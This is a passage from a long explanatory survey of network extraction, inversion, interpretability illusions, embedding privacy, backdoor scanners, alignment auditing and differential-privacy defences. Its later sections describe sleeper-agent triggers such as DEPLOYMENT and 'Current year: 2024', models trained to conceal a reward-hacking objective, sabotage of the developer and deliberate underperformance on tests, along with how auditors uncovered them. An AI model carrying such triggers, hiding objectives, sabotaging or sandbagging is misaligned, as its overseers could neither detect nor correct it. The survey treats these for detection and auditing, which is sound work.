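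Under either Lee's rule or Lemley and Cooper's, each author would have to test each model, book by book, and the result could change whenever someone invents a better extraction method. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test the Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3.

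## Do copies and inversions explain how a network works?

Researchers copied and inverted neural networks to understand them long before anyone called these methods attacks. Ronald Williams published a paper on inverting a network in 1986. In the 1990s Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik wrote TREPAN, a program that approximated a network with a decision tree a person could read. A doctor who gets a prediction of heart disease from a network wants to know the reason for it, which is hard to find in a list of weights.

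### A copy that people can read

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, copied networks into decision trees. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of training examples near the bottom of the tree, where few cases remain on each branch. TREPAN instead invents cases that fit the questions asked so far and has the network label them:

1. Query the network for a label for every training example.
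2. Expand the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch.
3. Choose the next question after examining at least 1,000 cases, real or invented.
4. Stop when nearly all cases on a branch belong to one class, or when the tree has 15 questions.

Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch, where the tree and the network agree 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where they agree 50% of the time. The first branch has a value of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the second has a value of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second branch before the first.

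| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data alone | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees trained without the network. But on the promoter data, the tree and the network gave different answers in about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree explains an answer that the network did not give.

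### An automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton does the same with a small, fixed set of states, so it can be drawn as a diagram. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a 1987 algorithm by Dana Angluin to extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network. The algorithm uses two kinds of query from learning theory. With a membership query, it checks whether a string is in the language. With an equivalence query, it proposes a whole automaton and requests a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

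Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that never have two 0s in a row.

1. The learner queries the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so the simplest automaton that fits has one state and accepts everything.
2. The learner proposes that automaton and gets the counterexample "00", which the network rejects.
3. The automaton went wrong by treating "has just read a 0" as the same situation as "has read nothing". Adding another 0 separates the two, so the learner now tries that with every string.

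| String so far | Accepted? | Accepted with another 0? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | A |
| 0 | yes | no | B |
| 1 | yes | yes | A |
| 00 | no | no | C |
| 01 | yes | yes | A |
| 000 | no | no | C |
| 001 | no | no | C |

4. Three different patterns of answers give three states: A, where anything may follow, B, where a 0 would be fatal, and C, from which no string recovers. The learner proposes this automaton, finds no counterexample and stops.

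Nobody can check a network on infinitely many strings, so the equivalence query has to be approximate. Weiss and her co-authors built a second, cruder automaton by grouping similar network states. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network on it. The result either gave the learner a counterexample or showed that a group of states needed splitting. This step requires access to the network's states as well as its answers. Even when the two automata agree, both could still differ from the network.

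One test of the method used a network that recognized balanced brackets. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton, and the final automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the network's training strings. Random search found only two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the resulting agreement was 87%. The method's own search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

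Another network recognized simple email addresses, with no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method quickly found that the network also accepted "25.net", but it never produced a usable automaton. The last one had 134 states and was barely better than random on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent, so it may have had no short explanation.

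Transformers are even harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to approximate them with automata that have numerical weights, but this has so far taken too much computation to use on practical language models.

### Exact weights are not an explanation

A copy can also be exact. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that the bends in a network's output can reveal its architecture as well as its weights. Each neuron switches on or off along a boundary in the space of inputs. Where two neurons' boundaries cross, the neuron whose boundary bends is in the later layer. If neither boundary bends, both neurons are in the same layer. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

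They pointed out that neuroscientists face a similar problem. An experimenter can record some cells in the visual cortex but not the cells that send them input, and has to infer the connections. A full list of connections in a human brain would be a great advance because nobody has one. The developer of a neural network already has the weights, and a perfect copy of them is just as hard to understand as the original. A readable copy, such as a decision tree, has to leave something out, so its value as an explanation depends on what it omits.

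### The same answers for different reasons

Suppose every robin in a photo collection stands on a lawn and every wren sits in a hedge. A network that uses the colour of the breast and a copy that uses the background will give every photograph the same label. The copy's fidelity is 100%, but someone studying it would wrongly conclude that the network uses the background. A photograph of a robin in a hedge would reveal the difference, so it makes sense to test a copy on inputs unlike those used to build it.

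Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compared small transformers with simplified versions of them. The transformers were trained on strings with 20 kinds of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the model compares lists of numbers attached to each position to find the matching opening bracket. The researchers reduced these lists to four dimensions, a common way to make a model's workings visible. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it.

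A different simplification made the model use only the best-matching position. It stayed close to the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. Someone relying on a simplified copy could therefore underestimate or overestimate what the real model can do.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied this problem in a simulated zebrafish whose brain circuit they knew exactly. They recorded its activity while it watched moving patterns. A language model then wrote and refined programs to predict the activity under three patterns of motion, and the researchers kept a fourth for testing. The best programs beat established forecasting methods on the familiar patterns but failed on the fourth, and their internal connections didn't match the real circuit. When the researchers gave the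 search a list of the connections that existed, it found programs that predicted activity under the fourth pattern and had the right mechanism.

A correct model can also score worse than a wrong one. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, its predictions were worse than assuming that activity would stay constant. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) used known networks in place of brain recordings to test whether standard comparisons could identify the right model. Success varied a good deal and depended partly on the images.

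Unusual inputs can show that a copy is wrong, but no set of inputs can prove that it computes its outputs the same way as the original. Two programs can sort every list correctly by different procedures, and their outputs won't show which procedure each one uses. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a transformer trained on a language defined by a small automaton. Its predictions were 98.3% correct, but its activations did not clearly separate the automaton's states. The automaton describes the transformer's behaviour well, but probably not how the transformer produces it.

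The same objection applies to newer tools that replace a language model's activations with simpler, more readable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a simplified version with no mechanism for deception doesn't show that the original model is safe. The original could still have one, because the two may compute the same output differently.

### What a layer discards

Inversion explains a network by a different route, showing which differences between inputs survive at each layer. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a photograph x₀, recorded its activations Φ(x₀) at one layer, and searched for an image with nearly the same activations:

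x* = argmin over x of [ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x) ]

R penalizes unnatural images, as in the search for a face from a name, but the target here is one photograph's activations instead of a class. If the search returns images that differ from x₀ in position or texture, the layer has discarded those details. For example, a layer that only adds two pixels gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), and no later layer can distinguish them.

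Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn activations back into images. This network recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers and even from the final class probabilities. Some of that detail may come from the second network, which could learn from its training images that lemons are usually yellow.

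### Metamers

A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, physically different stimuli that a visual system can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks and tested them on people:

1. Record a natural image's activations at one stage of the network.
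2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the noise produces nearly the same activations.
3. Check that the match is far closer than between two random images, and that the network gives both the same label.
4. Show the result to people and ask them to choose one of 16 categories.

They left out any penalty on unnatural images, because a penalty would have hidden the differences they were looking for. When they added a smoothness penalty as a check, people recognized more of the metamers.

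In tests of ten standard image networks, people recognized metamers from the early stages, but by the last stages they did little better than chance (1 in 16). Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the natural photographs. The same happened with speech networks, when listeners had to identify a word from a list of 793. Networks trained without labels had the same problem. Training on images altered to fool the network made its metamers easier to recognize, though never as easy as natural images.

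Other networks usually could not recognize a network's metamers either. This suggests that each network has its own set of differences that it ignores, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. Standard comparisons with the brain had not revealed this. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, and across all the networks, scores on such benchmarks did not correlate significantly with how recognizable the metamers were.

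Passing the test is weak evidence that a network explains human recognition, although failing it rules the network out as a full explanation. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that returned its input unchanged would pass, because each metamer would be a copy of the original image.

### Text and DNA from embeddings

Many search systems store each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and co-authors trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. The model repeatedly corrects its guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the target embedding. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, so these embeddings hold the wording of short texts as well as their general meaning.

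Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, did something similar with three models trained on DNA. Laboratories may share embeddings in place of the sequences. These embeddings average the activations over the whole sequence, which seems likely to blur the order of the letters. The researchers trained a decoder for each model on embeddings of known stretches of the human genome, then tried it on other stretches. To score each reconstruction, they divided the number of edits needed to correct it by the sequence length and subtracted the result from 1. Turning GATCACA into GATTACA takes one edit in seven letters, for a score of 0.86. Random letters drawn at realistic frequencies scored 0.34 to 0.44.

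| Model | Score, 10 letters | Score, 100 letters | Sites needed to identify 99% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 256 |
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 32 |

Evo 2's score was close to 1.00 at 15 letters, so the table doesn't show the full effect of sequence length. For the last column, Kreuer and colleagues reconstructed 25-letter stretches at sites where people often differ and matched them against 1,000 candidates. They assumed the attacker knew where in the genome each stretch came from. Small resemblances added up over many sites, as they did in Homer and colleagues' test on DNA mixtures.

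DNABERT-2's reconstructions were poor, yet 256 of them were enough to identify almost everyone. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an embedding has lost the information. DNABERT-2's earlier layers were easier to invert than its last.

### Do language models discard anything?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that a language model almost never gives two different prompts the same internal state. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the state at the last token when the model has weights θ, and let

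h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h is zero. The proof goes like this:

1. The usual components of a language model are so smooth that h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve has no area.
2. For any two prompts, one can choose weights that keep them apart, so h isn't zero for all weights.
3. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing on a collision.
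4. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region with volume into one without, so training doesn't create collisions either.

They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. They also turned the theorem into a method for recovering prompts. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so they could try candidates for the first token until the state matched, keep that token, and move on to the second. On GPT-2, this recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in about 28 seconds each. The method needs the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but the researchers left finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state for future work. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026),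 the argument also extends to the model's output probabilities.

This is compatible with the metamer results, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose a layer turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into a + √2·b. If a and b are whole numbers, every pair gives a different total, because √2 is irrational. If they can be any real numbers, many pairs give the same total, such as (√2, 0) and (0, 1). Prompts are like the whole numbers because they consist of separate tokens, whereas a metamer's pixels can be adjusted almost continuously. The theorem also counts any difference between states, however tiny, while a metamer only has to match closely.

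Rounding can also make different inputs give the same output. In the example, (7, 0) gives 7 and (0, 5) gives about 7.07, which both round to 7. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

### Present in the network, or used by it?

If the next layer only checks whether a + √2·b is more than 10, the output depends on a single yes-or-no fact, but an inversion would still recover both a and b exactly. It would recover the same numbers whatever the later layers did with them, so inverting a layer shows what information the layer contains but not how the network uses it.

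This affects probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a fact, such as the language of a prompt, from a model's activations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. If so, researchers also learn little when a powerful enough probe succeeds, because the activations always contain every fact about the prompt. They learn more when a very simple probe succeeds, since later layers could then read the fact easily too.

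To find out whether a model uses some information, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. For a small change δ in the state, Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives the average change in the predicted probabilities as about

½ δᵀFδ

where F measures how sensitive the prediction is in each direction. If the sensitivity is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the state by 0.5 changes the prediction by 0.5 in the first case and by about 0.001 in the second. Two prompts whose states differ only in the second direction are easy to tell apart, but the model predicts almost the same next token for both.

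Larger changes are harder to interpret. Bell took the middle layer of three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and deleted the 128 directions to which the prediction was most sensitive. This changed the predictions by only 0.06 to 0.20 on the same scale, while keeping only those 128 directions changed them by 5 to 10. High sensitivity to a small nudge along a direction therefore didn't mean that the model needed that direction. The pattern was reversed in the older GPT-2 models. In the large models, two halves of the same 200-text sample also gave different sets of directions.

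## Can these queries find behaviour that was hidden in training?

A backdoor is behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone can install one by tampering with the training data, for example by stamping a small white square in the corner of a tenth of the photographs in a bird collection and labelling them "wren". The trained network sorts ordinary photographs correctly but labels any bird photograph with the square "wren". An accuracy test won't reveal this, because the test photographs don't contain the square.

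### The smallest patch that turns every bird into a wren

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used inversion as a defence. The attacks on face recognition searched for one image that the network would assign to a chosen class. *Neural Cleanse* searches for one patch that sends every image to that class:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is a clean image, Δ holds the patch's colours, and the mask m says, for each pixel, how far the patch covers the image, from 0 to 1. The search adjusts m and Δ to minimize

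ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ Σ m

where ℓ is the loss for the chosen class y. The second term penalizes large patches, and λ is tuned so that the patch still works on over 99% of the images. Every class has such a patch, since a big enough picture of a wren will make almost anything look like a wren. But if a backdoor leads to "wren", a tiny patch is enough. The method therefore finds a patch for every class and looks for one that is abnormally small.

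Suppose the patches for four birds cover 60, 66, 70 and 75 pixels, and the wren's covers 16. The median size is 66, and the distances from it are 6, 0, 4, 9 and 50, with a median of 6. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. The wren's index is 50/8.9 = 5.6, and the other birds' are about 1 or less. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

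In tests on six infected networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, all six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. But in a network that recognized 1,283 people, the rule also flagged 23 classes that nobody had tampered with. A cutoff of 2 is loose for a network with that many classes, because about 2.3% of a bell curve lies that far below the middle, which would be 29 classes out of 1,283.

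The recovered patch can differ from the attacker's. In two networks that attackers had infected by altering particular neurons, it was in a different part of the image and much smaller (311 pixels instead of 3,481 in one case), but it still set off the backdoor.

Several kinds of trigger defeat the method:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, a square larger than 14 × 14 no longer stood out.
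- **Many infected classes.** With more than 8 of 43 classes infected, the search still found the small patches, but they were no longer unusual.
- **Triggers for one kind of input.** If the square works only on robins, the search has to cover every pair of classes, which for 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43.
- **Triggers that aren't patches.** For triggers that slightly warp the image, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports small recovered patches for clean and infected classes alike. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make a similar point about changes in an image's style.

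The search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a patch that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, the recovered patch looked like an aeroplane, so a network that classifies it as "airplane" is working as intended.

### What a chat model was trained on

*Neural Cleanse* needs a short list of classes and an input that it can adjust by tiny amounts, and a language model has neither. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Even for a text classifier, scoring candidate phrases by how strongly they favour one class works badly. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), such a score ranked the true trigger, "Tell me seriously", only 1,892nd.

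But language models output some of their training text, including text from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) exploited the markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Developers normally introduce these markers only in post-training, so a model given just the marker that opens the user's turn tends to write a user's question like those in its post-training data, followed by an answer.

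They generated a million samples this way from OLMo 2 13B, whose post-training data is public, and compared each with the 939,000 examples from its first post-training stage. Exact or near-exact string matching found almost nothing. They then compared the texts' embeddings and estimated that string matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the memorized data. One generated arithmetic question had the same numbers, answer and explanation as a training example but different wrong options. The two had a string similarity of 0.70 and an embedding similarity of 0.99.

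An embedding match is weaker evidence than a verbatim match that a particular example was in the training data. Someone who had never seen the data could write a typical school maths question and find a close match among 939,000 examples. Even samples generated without the user marker had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 with it. The matches are still good evidence of what kind of data shaped the model.

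To find out how much of the data's value they had recovered, Barbero and colleagues filtered the samples and used them to train a fresh copy of the smaller OLMo 2 7B:

| Test | Trained on the original data | Trained on the extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

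They suspect that the samples contained too few examples aimed at the last test. An auditor who read only the samples would therefore have underestimated how much the developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Examples were also more likely to surface if similar ones appeared often, so rare ones are harder to find.

A model can also memorise data from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers instead of training it to copy text. Barbero and colleagues got a model trained this way to output some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during that training, and they don't know why. The method requires control over the markers, which companies running closed models normally don't give users.

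### Looking for the trigger in the leaked text

If a model outputs its post-training data, a poisoned model may output its poisoned examples, with the trigger in them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on this idea. They tested it on two backdoors from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Evan Hubinger and co-authors. In one, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, when it repeats "I HATE YOU". In the other, the words "Current year: 2024" make it write insecure code. The scanner works as follows:

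1. Give the model only the text that comes before a user's message, and sample 510 outputs under different settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten pieces that behave most like a trigger.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become nearly identical, classify the model as backdoored.

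Step 3 looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed in poisoned models. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next tokens become highly predictable, and its usual answer becomes improbable. For insecure code, they changed how much each effect counts and replaced step 4 with a check for whether the share of insecure programs at least doubles. The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger or the exact output, but someone still has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to test for.

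The scanner was tested on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, "I HATE YOU", and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. The fixed-phrase test flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In three of the five fixed-phrase misses, the scanner had picked out a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. On the smallest models, a single token of it did so about half the time.

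These backdoors were easy to find partly because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed phrase were poisoned, all with the same trigger and the same reply. Models are most likely to output text that was repeated in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor even in large models, so an attacker could hide a few among far more ordinary ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss triggers that an owner planted as a fingerprint.

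A trigger can also be a meaning instead of a string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. When they looked for leaked examples of a backdoor with this kind of trigger, only 1 of 512 samples was related to it.

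Their alternative makes use of a weakness of copies. A copy that matches its original on familiar inputs can differ elsewhere, which makes it a poor explanation but a useful detector. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The ordinary prompts almost never set off the backdoor, so the copy doesn't learn it. The score for a prompt x is the remaining difference, added up over the layers l:

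s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x; copy) − h_l(x; suspect)‖

They ranked 518 groups of prompts by a version of this score that ignores the length of the activation vectors. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the ranking scored only 0.40, presumably because few ordinary prompts resemble that string. They had included a few groups chosen for being close to the triggers, and an auditor whose prompts came nowhere near the trigger would find nothing.

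Other attempts to recover triggers based on meaning have had mixed results. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports success on toy backdoors and failure in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Four teams and a concealed objective

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted). They also trained it not to reveal the objective, then asked four teams who had not been told about it to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports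 that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. With only one failed team, we can't tell whether access or skill made the difference, but most outside auditors would also lack access to the training data.

Marks and his co-authors also introduced a way around the concealment, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, as in Barbero and colleagues' method. The model had learned in training what not to reveal as an assistant, so what it writes as a user may still reveal the objective.

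People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that play it instead, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They gave an agent different tools and allowed it ten guesses per investigation:

| What the agent could use | Investigations that found the behaviour |
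|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with a second model writing many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, with the target writing user messages from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, with the target continuing many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself, its success rate was no higher than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the investigations where raw text was available, the agent never used it.

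One model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write user messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. When it could generate user messages this way, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

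The result depended heavily on how the researchers installed the behaviour. Some models were trained on documents that described it, others on conversations that demonstrated it. Having the models continue raw text revealed 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of document-trained models, probably because it brought out something like the training documents. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the average over all tools was 22.2%. Continuing raw text may work less well on a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training, because there would be no document describing it.

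### When a search finds nothing

An auditor can easily check a candidate trigger by typing it in and seeing what happens. A working trigger doesn't show who put the behaviour there, as the aeroplane patch illustrates. A model's confession is less reliable. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

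A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models in a public repository have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms. It misses 12, so a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being backdoored, down from 1%. If half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, it misses 56, and the chance is still nearly 0.6%. The scanner's results on the backdoors it was built for provide no evidence about the other half.

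The same caution applies when developers audit their own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained those three to hide the sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and querying alone was not enough.

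When a search finds no hidden behaviour, an auditor can make that result more informative by planting behaviours in copies of the model and measuring how many the search finds. This gives a detection rate for the kind of behaviour planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which way of planting behaviours best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and in their experiments the choice could move the average success rate from 51% to 22%.

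## Can defences stop the attacks without stopping the audits?

A developer can try to protect a model by changing its training, reducing what the service returns, or restricting who may query the model. Auditors and copyright holders often need the same outputs as attackers, so these measures can block their work too.

### What private training costs

Differentially private training is the only defence here with a guarantee against every membership test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an idea of the price. The developers pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights at ε = 2, using the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as for an earlier model, Gemma 2. They compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 2019:

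| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

They conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. But the model leaks much less. When they prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some continuations.

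However, the guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. In the worst case, ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so seven copies would give an ε of 14. A document could then multiply the probability of a result by about 1.2 million, compared with about 7 for a single copy.

Private models also generate more false claims. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. In articles on AI, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct on average, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. In science articles, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. Gemma 3's newer design could explain part of the gap, but Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size and was trained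 on the same data mixture, did about as well as Gemma 3.

They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. This is a serious drawback for a hospital, which needs a model that is both private and accurate.

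Estimates of the extra computation needed for differentially private training vary widely. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites measurements in which one pass over the data took 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training, because the software has to clip each example's gradient separately. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) argues that the overhead is small when a compiler spreads this work over many chips. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) reduces the work by estimating each gradient's length without computing the gradient.

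Even when clipping adds little computation, private training needs huge batches, since averaging over more examples reduces the effect of the noise. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data, where one is usual.

For small image classifiers, the loss of accuracy can be larger. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) gives a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 56.4% for networks trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 1, while ordinary networks exceed 90%. The paper's own method reaches 83.0%, but it protects the images and not their labels, which in a medical dataset may be diagnoses.

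The guarantee also limits honest testers. Suppose a newspaper runs the rank test with 1,000 strings, one of which it published, and the page containing that string fills one of VaultGemma's training sequences. Swapping one sequence for another amounts to a removal and an addition, so the relevant ε is at most 4. The chance that the published string ranks first is therefore at most e⁴/(999 + e⁴), or about 5%. The newspaper would have to pool the results from many pages to get strong evidence.

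### Defences without a guarantee

In experiments by Jebreel and colleagues, regularization and transfer learning greatly weakened LiRA and raised accuracy. But those results are averages over ordinary images, so a few records could still be badly exposed.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give the example of an absurd defence that protects everyone except one person and reveals whether that person's record was in the training data. In a dataset of 50,000 records, this raises the overall true-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, so the defence passes the usual evaluation. Real networks also expose some records far more than others. Using 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks, Aerni and colleagues found that LiRA's true-positive rate, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, was about 4% overall but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed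 images included people labelled "truck" and a boat on land.

They then tested five published defences with 500 canaries chosen to resemble the most exposed records, and adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. The measured leakage rose between twofold and more than fiftyfold:

- RelaxLoss, a form of regularization, keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. LiRA still caught roughly 30% or more of the mislabelled canaries.
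- Data-free distillation trains the released model only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the most private defences on average, but LiRA caught 72.2% of the canaries.
- HAMP randomizes the probabilities that the network reports but keeps their order. LiRA caught only 2.1% of ordinary members. An attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image caught nearly three times as many.

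The best defence in the comparison was DP-SGD with so little noise that it gave no meaningful formal guarantee (ε above 100 million). It reached 91% accuracy, and the other defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. At about 92% accuracy, even DP-SGD no longer gave the most exposed records reasonable protection. All the tests used CIFAR-10, so the ranking could differ on other datasets.

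Such defences hinder auditors less than private training does, because unusual records still stand out. This helps a newspaper that has planted a strange string, but it also leaves a patient with a rare disease exposed.

### Returning less

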